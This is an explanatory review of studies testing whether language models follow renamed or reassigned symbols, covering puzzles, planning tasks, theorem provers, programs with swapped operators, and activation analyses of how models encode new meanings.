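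To prevent this, experts swapped letters in 82 puzzles without breaking the grammar. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, so a swap had to keep those vowels in their pairs. The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 to 0.48. Some of the largest drops were on puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. On the harder puzzles, models generally lost more when the language had more speakers.

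The drop was similar on five puzzles from 2025 that had not yet appeared online, so the models were not just repeating published answers. Khouja and colleagues also removed the examples that a solver needs to work out the grammar. GPT-4o still got 8 percent of the answers right in the original spelling, compared with 2 percent after the swaps. In one case it used prior knowledge of Welsh to translate "A doctor went to Wales".

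To measure how much the new spelling affects people, they then gave 172 participants either the original or an altered version of one of six easier puzzles. Those with altered versions did 5.7 percent worse, and reasoning models did 5.8 percent worse on the same six. The new spelling hurt the models about as much as it hurt people on these puzzles, so the models' loss here isn't evidence that they had stopped following the rules. The trial didn't include the harder puzzles, so we don't know whether people would keep pace with the models on those.

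When Khouja and colleagues score each puzzle by the version on which a model did worst, GPT-5's score falls to 0.29. But taking the worst of several attempts lowers the score of any solver that makes occasional mistakes, so this number overstates the effect of spelling.

Familiar names can also lead a model to apply a rule it wasn't given. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and asked for the position after a series of moves. In one game, *farmers*, common sense suggests that a player who buys one kind of goods should lose any other kind already held, but the written rules omit this. Google's Gemini 2.5 models applied the missing rule anyway and gave sensible but incorrect positions. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether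 the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission.

### Which names replace the old ones?

The game study comes closest to asking for the state itself, because the correct answer is a full list of the facts true after the moves. Świechowski and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. One gives partial credit:

partial credit = facts in both lists / facts in either list

The other score counts only answers that are exactly right. If the correct state has 20 facts and the model gives 19 of them plus one false one, its partial-credit score is 19/21, or about 0.90, and its exact score is 0. The table shows both scores after five moves, for three kinds of replacement name. GPT-OSS 120B is an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

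| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro, partial credit | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact | GPT-OSS 120B, partial credit | GPT-OSS 120B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.865 | 0.734 | 0.688 | 0.389 |
| Placeholders (term1, term2) | 0.822 | 0.583 | 0.298 | 0.083 |
| Unrelated words | 0.852 | 0.523 | 0.237 | 0.014 |
| Random strings | 0.898 | 0.643 | 0.345 | 0.079 |

Without meaningful names, Gemini's exact score fell by between 9 and 21 points, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 39 percent to 8 percent or less. Świechowski and colleagues call the losses mild, which fairly describes Gemini's partial credit; it even rose with random strings. Gemini still got most of the facts right, but it made more small errors, and one error is enough to make an exact answer or a plan wrong. With placeholders, its exact score was 9 points lower than with the original names after one move and 18 points lower after ten.

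Unrelated words gave the lowest exact scores for all four models in the study. A word such as "chair" or "forest" has its own meaning, which may interfere with its role in the game. This would be a weaker version of the conflict that arises when + has to mean subtract. Placeholders have no such meaning, but they look alike and are easy to confuse. Random strings avoid both problems, and they earned the most partial credit of the three for every model. By contrast, o1-preview did better with unrelated words than with random strings, possibly because the format of its instructions changed or because the words had been public for longer.

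Some replacement names hurt planning much more than others. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a way of choosing names to make planning fail. These names caused steep drops in performance for two open reasoning models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, especially in Blocksworld. A test with only one set of names could therefore make the same model look robust or fragile, depending on the names chosen.

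### What can extra reasoning recover?

The same paper shows that a model can sometimes recover most of its lost performance. OpenAI's o4-mini produced valid plans for 60 percent of a set of obfuscated problems. When the researchers asked it to translate the names back into meaningful ones, its success rate rose to 98 percent. To do this, o4-mini had to work out from the rules what each action did, so it could clearly read them. In 2024, GPT-4 had gained much less, even though Valmeekam and colleagues gave it the translation. QwQ-32B appears to do something similar without an explicit translation, by forming its own internal meanings for the new words as it reasons.

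The o4-mini result doesn't explain why familiar names help. They may be easier to keep apart over a long plan, or they may let the model use solutions it learned in training. A puzzle with meaningful names but entirely new rules would help separate these explanations.

Extra time also seems to make up for missing names in mathematics, at least for some models. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) tested five models on the Natural Number Game, a set of 68 theorems about whole numbers written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Li scrambled the names of the definitions, axioms and theorems to different degrees and gave each model five attempts at every theorem. The models could plan in words before writing the proof. All five took longer with scrambled names. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also proved fewer theorems, while DeepSeek-R1,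 GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant change.

Li concludes that the last three maintained the same accuracy, but the test cannot show that. For GPT-5, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time if scrambling had no effect, which is weak evidence of a change. The theorems also kept the structure of ordinary arithmetic, so a model could in principle have recognised them, although Li found no output that mentioned recognising them.

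Partly scrambled names sometimes did more harm than fully scrambled ones. Li set the chance of altering each character to

P = λ^2.5

where λ is the noise level, from 0 to 1. At a level of 0.6, the chance is about 28 percent, which leaves many names partly readable. Li suggests that these remnants distract the models, much as unrelated words seem to have done in the games.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which held steady when Li scrambled the names, is far less steady under other changes. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, rewrote theorems in mathematically equivalent forms, for example by reordering their parts or using different notation. They argue that a prover should satisfy

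s(T) = s(T′)

for any two equivalent statements T and T′, where s is the chance that one attempt produces a valid proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved some theorems almost every time in one form and almost never in another. Its steadiness under renaming therefore doesn't mean that it ignores the surface of a problem.

Some models still fail completely without familiar names. *EvoPlan* (July 2026) reported that language models planning directly scored 0 percent on both Mystery Blocksworld and a version with randomised names. A system that combined the open model Qwen3-32B with a formal planning method solved 74.0 percent of the first set and 78.7 percent of the second.

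No one seems to have published a renaming test of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models by early December 2026. The results of Corrêa and colleagues suggest that newer models will lose a smaller share of their solved tasks after renaming, but the improvement has not been steady. Gemini 3 Pro lost a slightly larger share than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then lost less than half the share that Gemini 3 Pro had.

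## What happens when familiar symbols are given new meanings?

Obfuscation removes the hints that familiar names give about their meanings, whereas symbol reassignment makes those hints misleading. In obfuscated Blocksworld, a model that loses track of what "attack" does has no obvious meaning to fall back on. But if a program's rules say that + subtracts, a model that loses track of the rule can still fall back on addition and answer 7 for 5 + 2. To get 3, it has to follow the stated rule and also suppress the usual meaning of +.

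Reassignment is therefore a harder test than obfuscation, and its errors are more informative. A model that fails to override a symbol's familiar meaning gives one particular wrong answer, which a researcher can work out in advance, whereas a model with no familiar meaning to rely on can go wrong in many ways.

Larger models can be worse at using familiar symbols with new meanings. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which bigger models do worse, attributes some of these failures to strong priors. In one example, Miceli-Barone and colleagues swapped two of Python's built-in functions and found that larger models completed the code less accurately. An instruction can also override a prior only partly. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), telling models to interpret one everyday word as another changed their predictions of the next word,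 but the size of the change depended on the context. Those models had no chance to write out their reasoning.

### A two-line program under two sets of rules

The most detailed evidence on formal tasks comes from PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark presented in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026). A model receives a program in C*, a cut-down version of C, and the complete rules of the language, with instructions to run the program using only those rules.

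One version of the rules uses small-step semantics, which splits the running of a program into the smallest possible operations. C* needs 78 such rules. Slightly simplified, the rule for adding two numbers is:

if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃

Here σ is the state, the current value of every variable. The angle brackets hold the part of the program still to be computed, and the arrow points to what replaces it. When a program reaches 5 + 2, this rule replaces it with 7. Other rules look up a variable in σ or store a new value there.

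Consider this program, in which n is a variable:

n = 5;
n = (n + 2);

The table runs it under the ordinary rules and again with + and − exchanged, leaving out rules that only pass a step along.

| Operation | Ordinary rules | + and − exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Store the first value | n is 5 | n is 5 |
| Look up n | n + 2 becomes 5 + 2 | n + 2 becomes 5 + 2 |
| Compute + | 5 + 2 becomes 7 | 5 + 2 becomes 3 |
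| Store the result | n is 7 | n is 3 |

The two runs differ only in the rule for +. A model that tracks the state perfectly but uses the ordinary meaning of + once will answer 7.

Thimmaiah and colleagues made two altered versions of the language. In the swapped version, six pairs of operators exchange meanings: + with −, * with /, < with >, <= with >=, == with !=, and "and" with "or". In the other version, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords such as "while" and "break". This change is obfuscation, because the rare letters have no everyday meaning for a model to override.

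The models were given a rule for the new meaning and one solved example. The example's template inserts whichever symbol currently means addition, so when the symbols are swapped, the models should have seen a line like "ans = a − b", where a = 10 and b = 23, with the answer 33.

### The tasks and the models

PLSemanticsBench has three tasks. In the first, the model gives the final value of every variable, and a single wrong value makes the answer wrong. In the second, it lists, in order, the rules needed to run one statement. For "n = (n + 1)", these are the rules for looking up a variable, adding and storing. In the third, it writes a full trace of the program, with every rule and the state after each one.

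The programs come from three sources. People adapted 162 from coding problems and replaced the variable names with random strings. These programs have a median length of 19 lines. A language model translated another 165 from C++, and these have a median length of 106 lines. A program generator wrote the last 165, which have a median length of 794 lines and contain deeply nested loops and conditions.

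Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The four non-reasoning models were Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and each answered once directly and once with a chain of thought. The seven reasoning models were QwQ-32B, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three distilled models, which are smaller open models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

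To check that the models could read the notation, Thimmaiah and colleagues had them match rules to plain-English descriptions, with five options per question and 200 questions for each version of the rules. Most models were close to perfect, even with swapped operators. Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at about 80 to 90 percent, when they had to pick the small-step rule that matched a description. They mostly confused neighbouring rules, such as those for the left and right sides of the same operation.

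### Swapped operators and rare letters

The next table gives the percentage of short human-written programs for which each model got every final value right. All scores are for small-step rules, and Llama wrote a chain of thought.

| Model | Ordinary symbols | Rare letters | Swapped operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 48 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
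| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

For the first five models, swapping the meanings of familiar symbols lowered scores far more than using rare letters. The distilled Qwen 32B lost 18 points with rare letters, when it had to learn every symbol from the rules, and 92 points when familiar symbols changed meaning. It could clearly use unfamiliar rules, so most of the 92-point loss must come from something specific to swapping. Gaps this large can't be due to chance, because the reasoning models' scores had a standard deviation of at most 5.2 points across three runs.

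Writing out steps didn't help Llama override the old meanings. With ordinary symbols, a chain of thought raised its score from 25 to 77 percent, but with swapped operators its score went from 5 to 2 percent. If the model uses the old meaning of "+" and writes "5 + 2 = 7" in its chain of thought, every later step will carry the wrong value forward.

The altered versions test whether a model uses the rules, while scores on the ordinary versions are only weak evidence of this. GPT-5-mini got every short ordinary program right even when the prompt contained no rules, because it had already learned what the symbols meant.

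Tokenisation probably doesn't explain the trouble with rare letters. Each of those letters splits into several tokens, which nearly doubles the length of a typical program, so Thimmaiah and colleagues tried other unusual symbols that take one token each. GPT-4o-mini's score stayed about the same, at 7.0 percent compared with 8.4. They ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini, whose score was already close to zero.

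Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on short programs with swapped operators, so a language model can override the operators' usual meanings in such programs. On the machine-generated programs, it fell from 69 percent with ordinary symbols to 47 percent with rare letters and 39 percent with swapped operators. GPT-5-mini fell from 55 percent to 23 and 17 percent under the same conditions. For both models, replacing the familiar symbols with rare letters caused most of the drop on these programs, and swapping the operators' meanings instead lowered scores by another 6 to 8 points.

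The number of steps alone doesn't explain why Gemini handled short programs but not the machine-generated ones. The translated programs run for nearly as many steps as the machine-generated ones (medians of 180 and 190), yet Gemini lost only 7 points on them under swapping. The machine-generated programs have far more text and more complicated conditions, which may make it harder to keep applying the new meanings. There appear to be no published results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models on the benchmark, so its scores are for models more than a year old.

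### Could the notation be to blame?

QwQ-32B's 7 percent under swapping has a second possible explanation. In the small-step rule for addition, the sign + appears twice. Inside the brackets it is a symbol in the program, while in the condition it means ordinary addition. Written the same way, the swapped rule is:

if v₃ = v₁ − v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃

The minus sign in the condition means ordinary subtraction, but another rule says that − in a program now means addition. A model that also applies this new meaning to the condition adds, and answers 7 for 5 + 2. It has applied the new rules too broadly, but its answer is the same as if it had ignored them.

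PLSemanticsBench also has a version of the rules that avoids this problem by using the K framework, a system for defining programming languages. K rules write ordinary arithmetic differently from program symbols. For example, the rule for addition turns "I1 + I2" into "I1 +Int I2", where "+Int" means ordinary integer addition. With K rules, QwQ-32B scored 71 percent when the symbols' meanings were swapped. The K rules also combine several small steps into one, so the clearer notation may not fully explain this score.

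The notation explains less of the other models' difficulty, since they had trouble with reassigned symbols even when the rules separated the two uses of each sign. With swapped K rules, the distilled Qwen 32B scored 21 percent, compared with 93 percent with ordinary ones, and DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B scored 2 percent. o3-mini did worse with the swapped K rules than with the swapped small-step ones, at 41 percent compared with 63.

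### Choosing a rule without tracking a state

A model must apply each rule and carry the values from line to line to get a program's final values right. The rule-listing task removes most of the second demand, because the prompt gives the current value of every variable and nothing changes until the last step. Thimmaiah and colleagues ensured this by cutting down longer statements, for instance by replacing a loop's body with a command to halt.

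Losing track of a changing state can't explain why a model does worse on this task when operators are swapped. The clearest case is o3-mini with the K rules, where it listed the right rules 93 percent of the time with ordinary symbols, 84 percent with rare letters and 65 percent with swapped operators. Rare letters, which gave no help, lowered its score by 9 points, while swapped operators, which were misleading, lowered it by 28. The 19-point difference is good evidence that o3-mini's priors interfered with its choice of rules.

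Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that most models fail to choose rules reliably when symbols' meanings are swapped, but with the small-step rules, most models' losses were small or absent. The distilled Qwen 32B lost 9 points on listing rules, compared with 92 on final values. QwQ-32B lost 5, compared with 91, and GPT-5-mini gained a point on listing rules.

These small losses don't show that the models had overcome their priors. A model can name the rule for "n + 1" by finding the one with a + in the brackets, without knowing whether + adds or subtracts. The new meaning matters mainly when a comparison decides which rule applies next. A model could therefore list the rules for our two-line program correctly and still compute 7.

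PLSemanticsBench's score for final values depends on both overriding familiar meanings and keeping track of values. Gemini's results help separate these abilities a little. When symbols kept their usual meanings, its score fell from 99 percent on short programs to 69 percent on machine-generated ones, so a conflict between old and new meanings can't explain that drop.

Full traces are harder still. No model got more than 35 percent of them right, even on the short programs, and only four models got any right. Swapping the operators didn't cause these low scores. With small-step rules, Gemini got 32 percent of traces right with ordinary symbols and 35 percent with either of the altered versions. GPT-5-mini got only 17 percent right with ordinary symbols, although its final values were always correct. One missing or misnumbered rule makes a whole trace wrong, and the median program has 20 steps.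 A model that got each step right 95 percent of the time would get only about 36 percent of 20-step traces right.

### Do the wrong answers follow the old rules?

The most direct sign of a prior would be a wrong answer that matches what the ordinary rules give. This would be easy to check by running every program under both sets of rules, but Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers match. Their evidence is that scores fall much further under swapping, but scores don't show which wrong answers the models gave.

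With swapped small-step rules, the distilled Qwen 32B got 36 percent of individual variables right, while QwQ-32B and GPT-4o-mini, the latter answering directly, each got 38 percent. These scores are oddly close for such different models, which had scored 98, 100 and 61 percent respectively with ordinary symbols.

One explanation is that all three models used the symbols' old meanings. Some variables have the same value under both sets of rules, such as one that the program sets to 5 and never changes. A model that ignored the new meanings would get all of those variables right and most of the others wrong. But a model that was confused by the new meanings would probably get those variables right too, because they are easy, so this pattern only suggests that the models relied on the old meanings.

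A follow-up study from the same group comes closer to an answer. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a C* program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error would break. They made five faulty copies of each valid program. The faults were dividing by zero, taking a remainder after division by zero, using an undeclared variable, and putting "break" or "continue" outside a loop.

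Under swapping, * means divide, so a division by zero looks like 3045 * 0, which is normally a valid multiplication. Marinov and colleagues found that the models missed more divisions by zero under swapping and attribute this to a bias toward the usual meaning of division.

The overall scores suggest that the bias was strong. Division by zero is the only one of the five faults that involves a swapped symbol. It accounts for a sixth of the programs, so a model that missed every case would lose about 17 points. The three best models were the distilled Qwen 32B and, with a chain of thought, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. On short programs, they scored 97 to 99 percent with ordinary symbols and lost between 18 and 27 points under swapping. These losses are roughly what we would expect if the models missed nearly every division by zero and made a few other mistakes.

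The confusion over signs in the small-step rules can't easily explain these errors. Under the rule for division by zero, the program stops with an error if v₂ is 0, and this condition contains no arithmetic sign that a model could reinterpret. A model that calls 3045 * 0 valid has most likely read * as multiplication.

In the follow-up, new symbols lowered scores on short programs by a median of 32 points across all models, while swapping lowered them by 19. This seems to contradict PLSemanticsBench, but the medians don't show which change is harder to handle, because the two changes affected different numbers of problems. The new symbols also replaced "break" and "continue", which two of the five faults depend on, while swapping left those words alone. Many of the largest losses with new symbols were also in models that answered directly. With the K rules, Ministral 3 14B fell from 90 to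 32 percent without a chain of thought and from 99 to 91 percent with one.

### Sums that read as questions

It is easiest to tell that a model has followed a symbol's old meaning when that meaning has nothing to do with arithmetic. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses sums in which words stand for the digits and operators. In one, "what" is 3, "is" is 4 and "France" is the plus sign. The prompt lists all the substitutions and asks for the result of "what is the capital of France , answer in one word", which stands for 34825 + 6071. The right answer is 40896. A model that replies "Paris" has used the words' ordinary meanings instead of the ones given in the prompt.

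They used the same five sums at five levels of distraction and ran each one ten times per level. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, and two DeepSeek models, V3 and the reasoning model R1. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| What stands for the digits and operators | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
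| Random words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Words that form a statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Words that ask for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| Words that ask for a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Random words by themselves reduced performance only slightly, although unrelated dictionary words were the worst replacements in the game study. The large drops came when the words formed a request that a chatbot would normally answer.

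The models replied to the sentence instead of doing the sum in only 10 of their 400 answers to these requests, seven from R1 and three from o1. These ten are direct evidence of a prior, but they are a small part of the problem. GPT-4o always tried to do the sum, even when it got 60 percent of the answers wrong.

De Leeuw and colleagues suggest that writing a chain of thought may make models more vulnerable, because only the two reasoning models ever replied to the sentence. But o1, one of those two, was the most accurate of the four models and made mistakes only at the hardest level. V3 did much better than R1, but V3 also wrote out its steps in its answers, so the two models don't differ in whether they write steps.

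There are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. The fifty answers at each level come from only five sums, so, like the GSM-Symbolic variants, they provide less evidence than fifty separate questions would. GPT-4o and R1 have exactly the same scores at four of the five levels, which is surprising and could be a copying error. The words "answer in one word" may also have led some models to skip the working they needed for the addition, and De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this phrase could have affected the results. But it can't explain GPT-4o's fall to 60 percent on requests for longer text, because those requests invite a long answer.

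They also tried a few of the hardest sentences on o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, through the ChatGPT website. In the one case they show, o3 identified the sum behind the question about France but answered 9496. The summary of its reasoning mentioned Paris.

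## Can a model build its own meaning for unfamiliar symbols?

To follow the rules of the renamed Blocksworld, a model needs some internal record that "attack" stands for "pick up". In February 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for such a record in QwQ-32B. They chose this open model because it solved about a third of the renamed puzzles, more than any other model they tried.

They generated 300 four-block puzzles and wrote each one with 15 different sets of replacement names. They also measured accuracy on five extra sets. The table gives the action names in eight of the 20 sets.

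| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65% |
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48% |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |

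Names that fit together in some other way, such as gardening terms or pairs of opposites, tended to hurt performance the most. Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that such names make it harder for the model to disregard their ordinary meanings. The set beginning with "release" amounts to symbol reassignment, since "release" means pick up and "grasp" means put down. Cooking terms are an exception, because QwQ-32B did about as well with them as with nonsense words.

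The random strings gave the best result because QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated them. It finished in about 2,000 tokens, far fewer than usual. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore left this set out of their activation analysis. They saw no sign that the model recognised the puzzle with the other 14 sets.

### What does each average remove?

When QwQ-32B writes "attack", its activations at that point reflect the word itself, the sentence around it and the blocks involved, as well as any meaning it has worked out for the action. Kharlapenko and colleagues used three steps to isolate that meaning. For an action a and a name set N, they first computed:

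r(a, N) = average activation over recent mentions of a

The mentions come from a window of about 100 tokens in a batch of 40 chains of thought. Averaging them removes details that vary between mentions, such as which block the model is discussing, but keeps the ordinary meaning of "attack" and anything that usually appears near the word.

The second step centres the result:

c(a, N) = r(a, N) − average of r over the four actions in N

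This removes whatever the four names have in common, such as being actions or belonging to the same theme. The last step averages over the name sets:

m(a) = average of c(a, N) over all name sets

"Attack", "illuminate" and "whisper" share little except that each stands for picking up a block, so averaging should mostly cancel out their ordinary meanings. If 14 unrelated meanings contributed equally, the remainder would still be about 1/√14, or 27 percent, as large as each one. The average also keeps everything else that the name sets share, whether or not it relates to what the action does.

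### How alike do the names become?

Kharlapenko and colleagues compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between vectors for the same action under different names rose until about 7,000 tokens into the chain of thought, then levelled off. Around that point, QwQ-32B usually stopped examining single actions and began to build sequences of them. In the deeper layers, the vectors grouped by action instead of by name set.

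Each vector also grew less like the averages for the other three actions, which Kharlapenko and colleagues take as a sign that the model was learning to tell the actions apart. But much of this effect comes from centring, which makes the four averages add up to zero, so a vector that moves towards one of them must move away from the others overall.

The vectors for the ordinary names changed too. Early in the chain of thought, the vector for "pick up" had almost no similarity to the shared encoding of its replacements, but it moved towards that encoding as the model reasoned. The model therefore adapts its encoding even when the name already makes the meaning clear.

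QwQ-32B's base model, which lacked the reasoning training, adapted in much the same way when it read QwQ-32B's chains of thought, though slightly more slowly. It solved none of the renamed puzzles when it had to write its own chains of thought. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B also developed similar vectors for the same action, yet it solved only 8 percent of the puzzles with the "attack" names. These encodings are therefore not enough to solve the puzzles.

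Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that language models in general adapt this way, and that reasoning models benefit because they write enough text for this adaptation to happen. Alternatively, the vectors may grow alike simply because QwQ-32B's text uses the different names in similar ways, which any model reading the text would pick up.

### Does changing the vectors change the answers?

To test whether the model uses these encodings, Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from 7,000 tokens into successful chains of thought and inserted them early in others. At each mention of an action or fact between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced the activation h with a mixture:

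new h = ⅔h + ⅓v

Here v is the late vector. They then rescaled the result to the original length of h and tested the method on 100 puzzles not used to compute v.

With the "attack" names, accuracy rose from 33 to 43 percent using vectors from the same name set, and to 44 percent using vectors averaged across sets. These are the best results from four layers, for the name set that improved most. Across all 14 sets, accuracy rose by an average of 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the layer and the type of vector. Three of the eight combinations of layer and vector type were significant at the 5 percent level, but none would be after a standard correction for running eight tests.

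The controls make the result less clear. At layer 20, random vectors lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while the averaged vectors raised it by 1.8. If we treat the two results as independent, the 2.2-point gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance could explain it. In the first ten layers, even random vectors improved accuracy, probably because they disrupted the misleading meanings of the words.

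A smaller test gave each action the vector for a different action. This reduced accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors represent the meanings of particular actions. From about layer 30, however, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones, so gains in those layers don't show that the model was using what each action means.

Removing the encodings gave somewhat better evidence. Subtracting an action's own vector lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting another action's vector (standard error 1.1 points). The effect is small, but it depends on matching the vector to the action.

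Kharlapenko and colleagues also replaced the activations for each name outright with vectors built from the averages, between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. The model did better when each action got its own average than when they shuffled the averages. But it kept reasonable accuracy even when one vector stood for every action, so the small drop in accuracy after replacement is weak evidence that the averages contain the actions' meanings. The original names remained in the prompt and the rest of the chain of thought, so the model could probably recover the lost information from them.

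### Could nearby words explain the similarity?

The averaging method comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*). They gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists of common words such as "apple" and "bird". Each word had a place on a hidden grid, and each word in the list was next to the previous one on the grid. After enough words, the averaged vectors formed a recognisable map of the grid. When the words were days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual order continued to dominate the vectors and the new order appeared in weaker directions, but the model could still predict neighbours in the new ring.

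Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed a simpler explanation. Some attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention update, copy information from the previous word into the current one. Since the previous word in these lists is always a neighbour on the grid, averaging many mentions gives roughly:

new vector = word's own vector + average of its neighbours' vectors

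Arditi applied this formula once to random vectors, and a map of the grid appeared. In Llama, switching off 32 attention heads that look up what followed the current word earlier in the text cut accuracy from about 90 to 40 percent. The map stayed intact, so the map alone was not enough to do the task.

The map may still help the model predict correct neighbours. Ransome tested this in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* by removing the three directions that held most of the map. The probability that the model gave to correct neighbours fell from 89 to 70 percent, while removing three random directions had no effect. The test used only one arrangement of words, and the deleted directions may also have helped the model identify the current word.

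Nearby words could affect the QwQ-32B results in a similar way. Stack and unstack involve two blocks, while pick up and put down involve one. Pick up and unstack begin a move, while put down and stack finish it. The number of blocks and the place in the move together identify each of the four actions under any set of names. The vectors could therefore become similar across name sets without encoding what must be true before an action or what it changes.

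*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) found that activations in reasoning text depend on what comes just before them. Hiding the preceding 30 tokens weakened a model's internal signal for the kind of reasoning step it was starting. A useful control for QwQ-32B would be to put each action name in the same neutral sentence after the chain of thought and see whether the names' vectors still group by action.

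### Can a model use a meaning it has encoded?

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models (three from Google's Gemma 3 family, and OLMo 2 13B) could use newly encoded meanings in another task. Each model received the same kind of word list, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two places down the grid", and then had to apply the rule to a new word.

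The models' activations reflected the grid, but their accuracy reached only about 40 percent on a four-by-four grid and was lower in most other settings. When the prompt gave the position of every word, some models scored above 75 percent. The models could often work out the rule from the examples. Much of the difficulty was therefore in using the grid they had encoded.

Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which could reason at length, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. However, the two Gemini models were almost perfectly accurate when the prompt described the grid. Blocksworld is easier in this respect because its prompt states the rules, so the model doesn't have to infer them from examples.

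### Symbols for a role

A simpler task gives stronger evidence of abstract symbols. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. After two examples of ABA, such as "cat dog cat", the model might see "sun tree" and have to answer "sun". It was right 95 percent of the time, even though the words were random.

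Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that do this in stages. The first group marks words by their role, A or B. The second predicts which role comes next, and the third finds the word that has that role. To separate roles from words, they patched activations between pairs of prompts in which the same word was A in one and B in the other. The model's answers shifted towards the answer that fitted the new role. This test avoids the main weakness of the QwQ-32B comparison, because the word stays the same while its role changes.

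Switching off the heads in any one of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. But the role markers still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why a problem's content affects models' reasoning even when it shouldn't matter, as it did with QwQ-32B's name sets.

Whether a network learns such symbols seems to depend on its training data. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns. In some training sets any word could play either role, while in others each word was always A or always B. Networks trained on either kind of set were almost perfect on new problems like those in their training.

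Li and Webb then changed the internal marker for the role and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 98 percent of cases when words had appeared in both roles during training, and in almost none when each word had appeared in only one. Among networks trained with one role per word, those with a vocabulary of only 100 words also failed when the words switched roles, because they had learned which words went with which role. Those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded after the switch.

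A language model's training text uses words in far more varied ways, so large models may plausibly learn role symbols too. But Li and Webb leave open how their results apply to large models, and their networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama.

### From a symbol to a state

In the rule s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), the QwQ-32B vectors give evidence about the action a and perhaps part of the rule f, but not about s, the arrangement of the blocks. A model could treat "attack" exactly like "pick up" and still lose track of which block is on top. A probe that works across name sets, followed by activation patching, could show whether QwQ-32B keeps an internal record of the arrangement.

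Small models can learn to follow several steps with symbols that have no fixed value. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained one on 17-line programs with lines such as "b = 8" and "q = b". Finding a variable's value meant following up to four such links. The model first learned to give the number from one of the first two lines, which was right 56 percent of the time, and later reached more than 99.9 percent accuracy.

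Patching showed that the trained model usually passed the number along the chain of variables. But when the answer was on the first line, it often sent the number straight to the end, as its earlier heuristic had done. The model had kept the heuristic and added a general method, which it used when the heuristic would fail.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, used a task closer to tracking the boxes. Their small transformer read equations such as "kb = i". Each letter stood for an element of a mathematical group, such as one of the six ways to shuffle three objects, and two letters together meant combining their elements. The letters changed meaning in every sequence, so the model had to work out what they meant from the equations each time.

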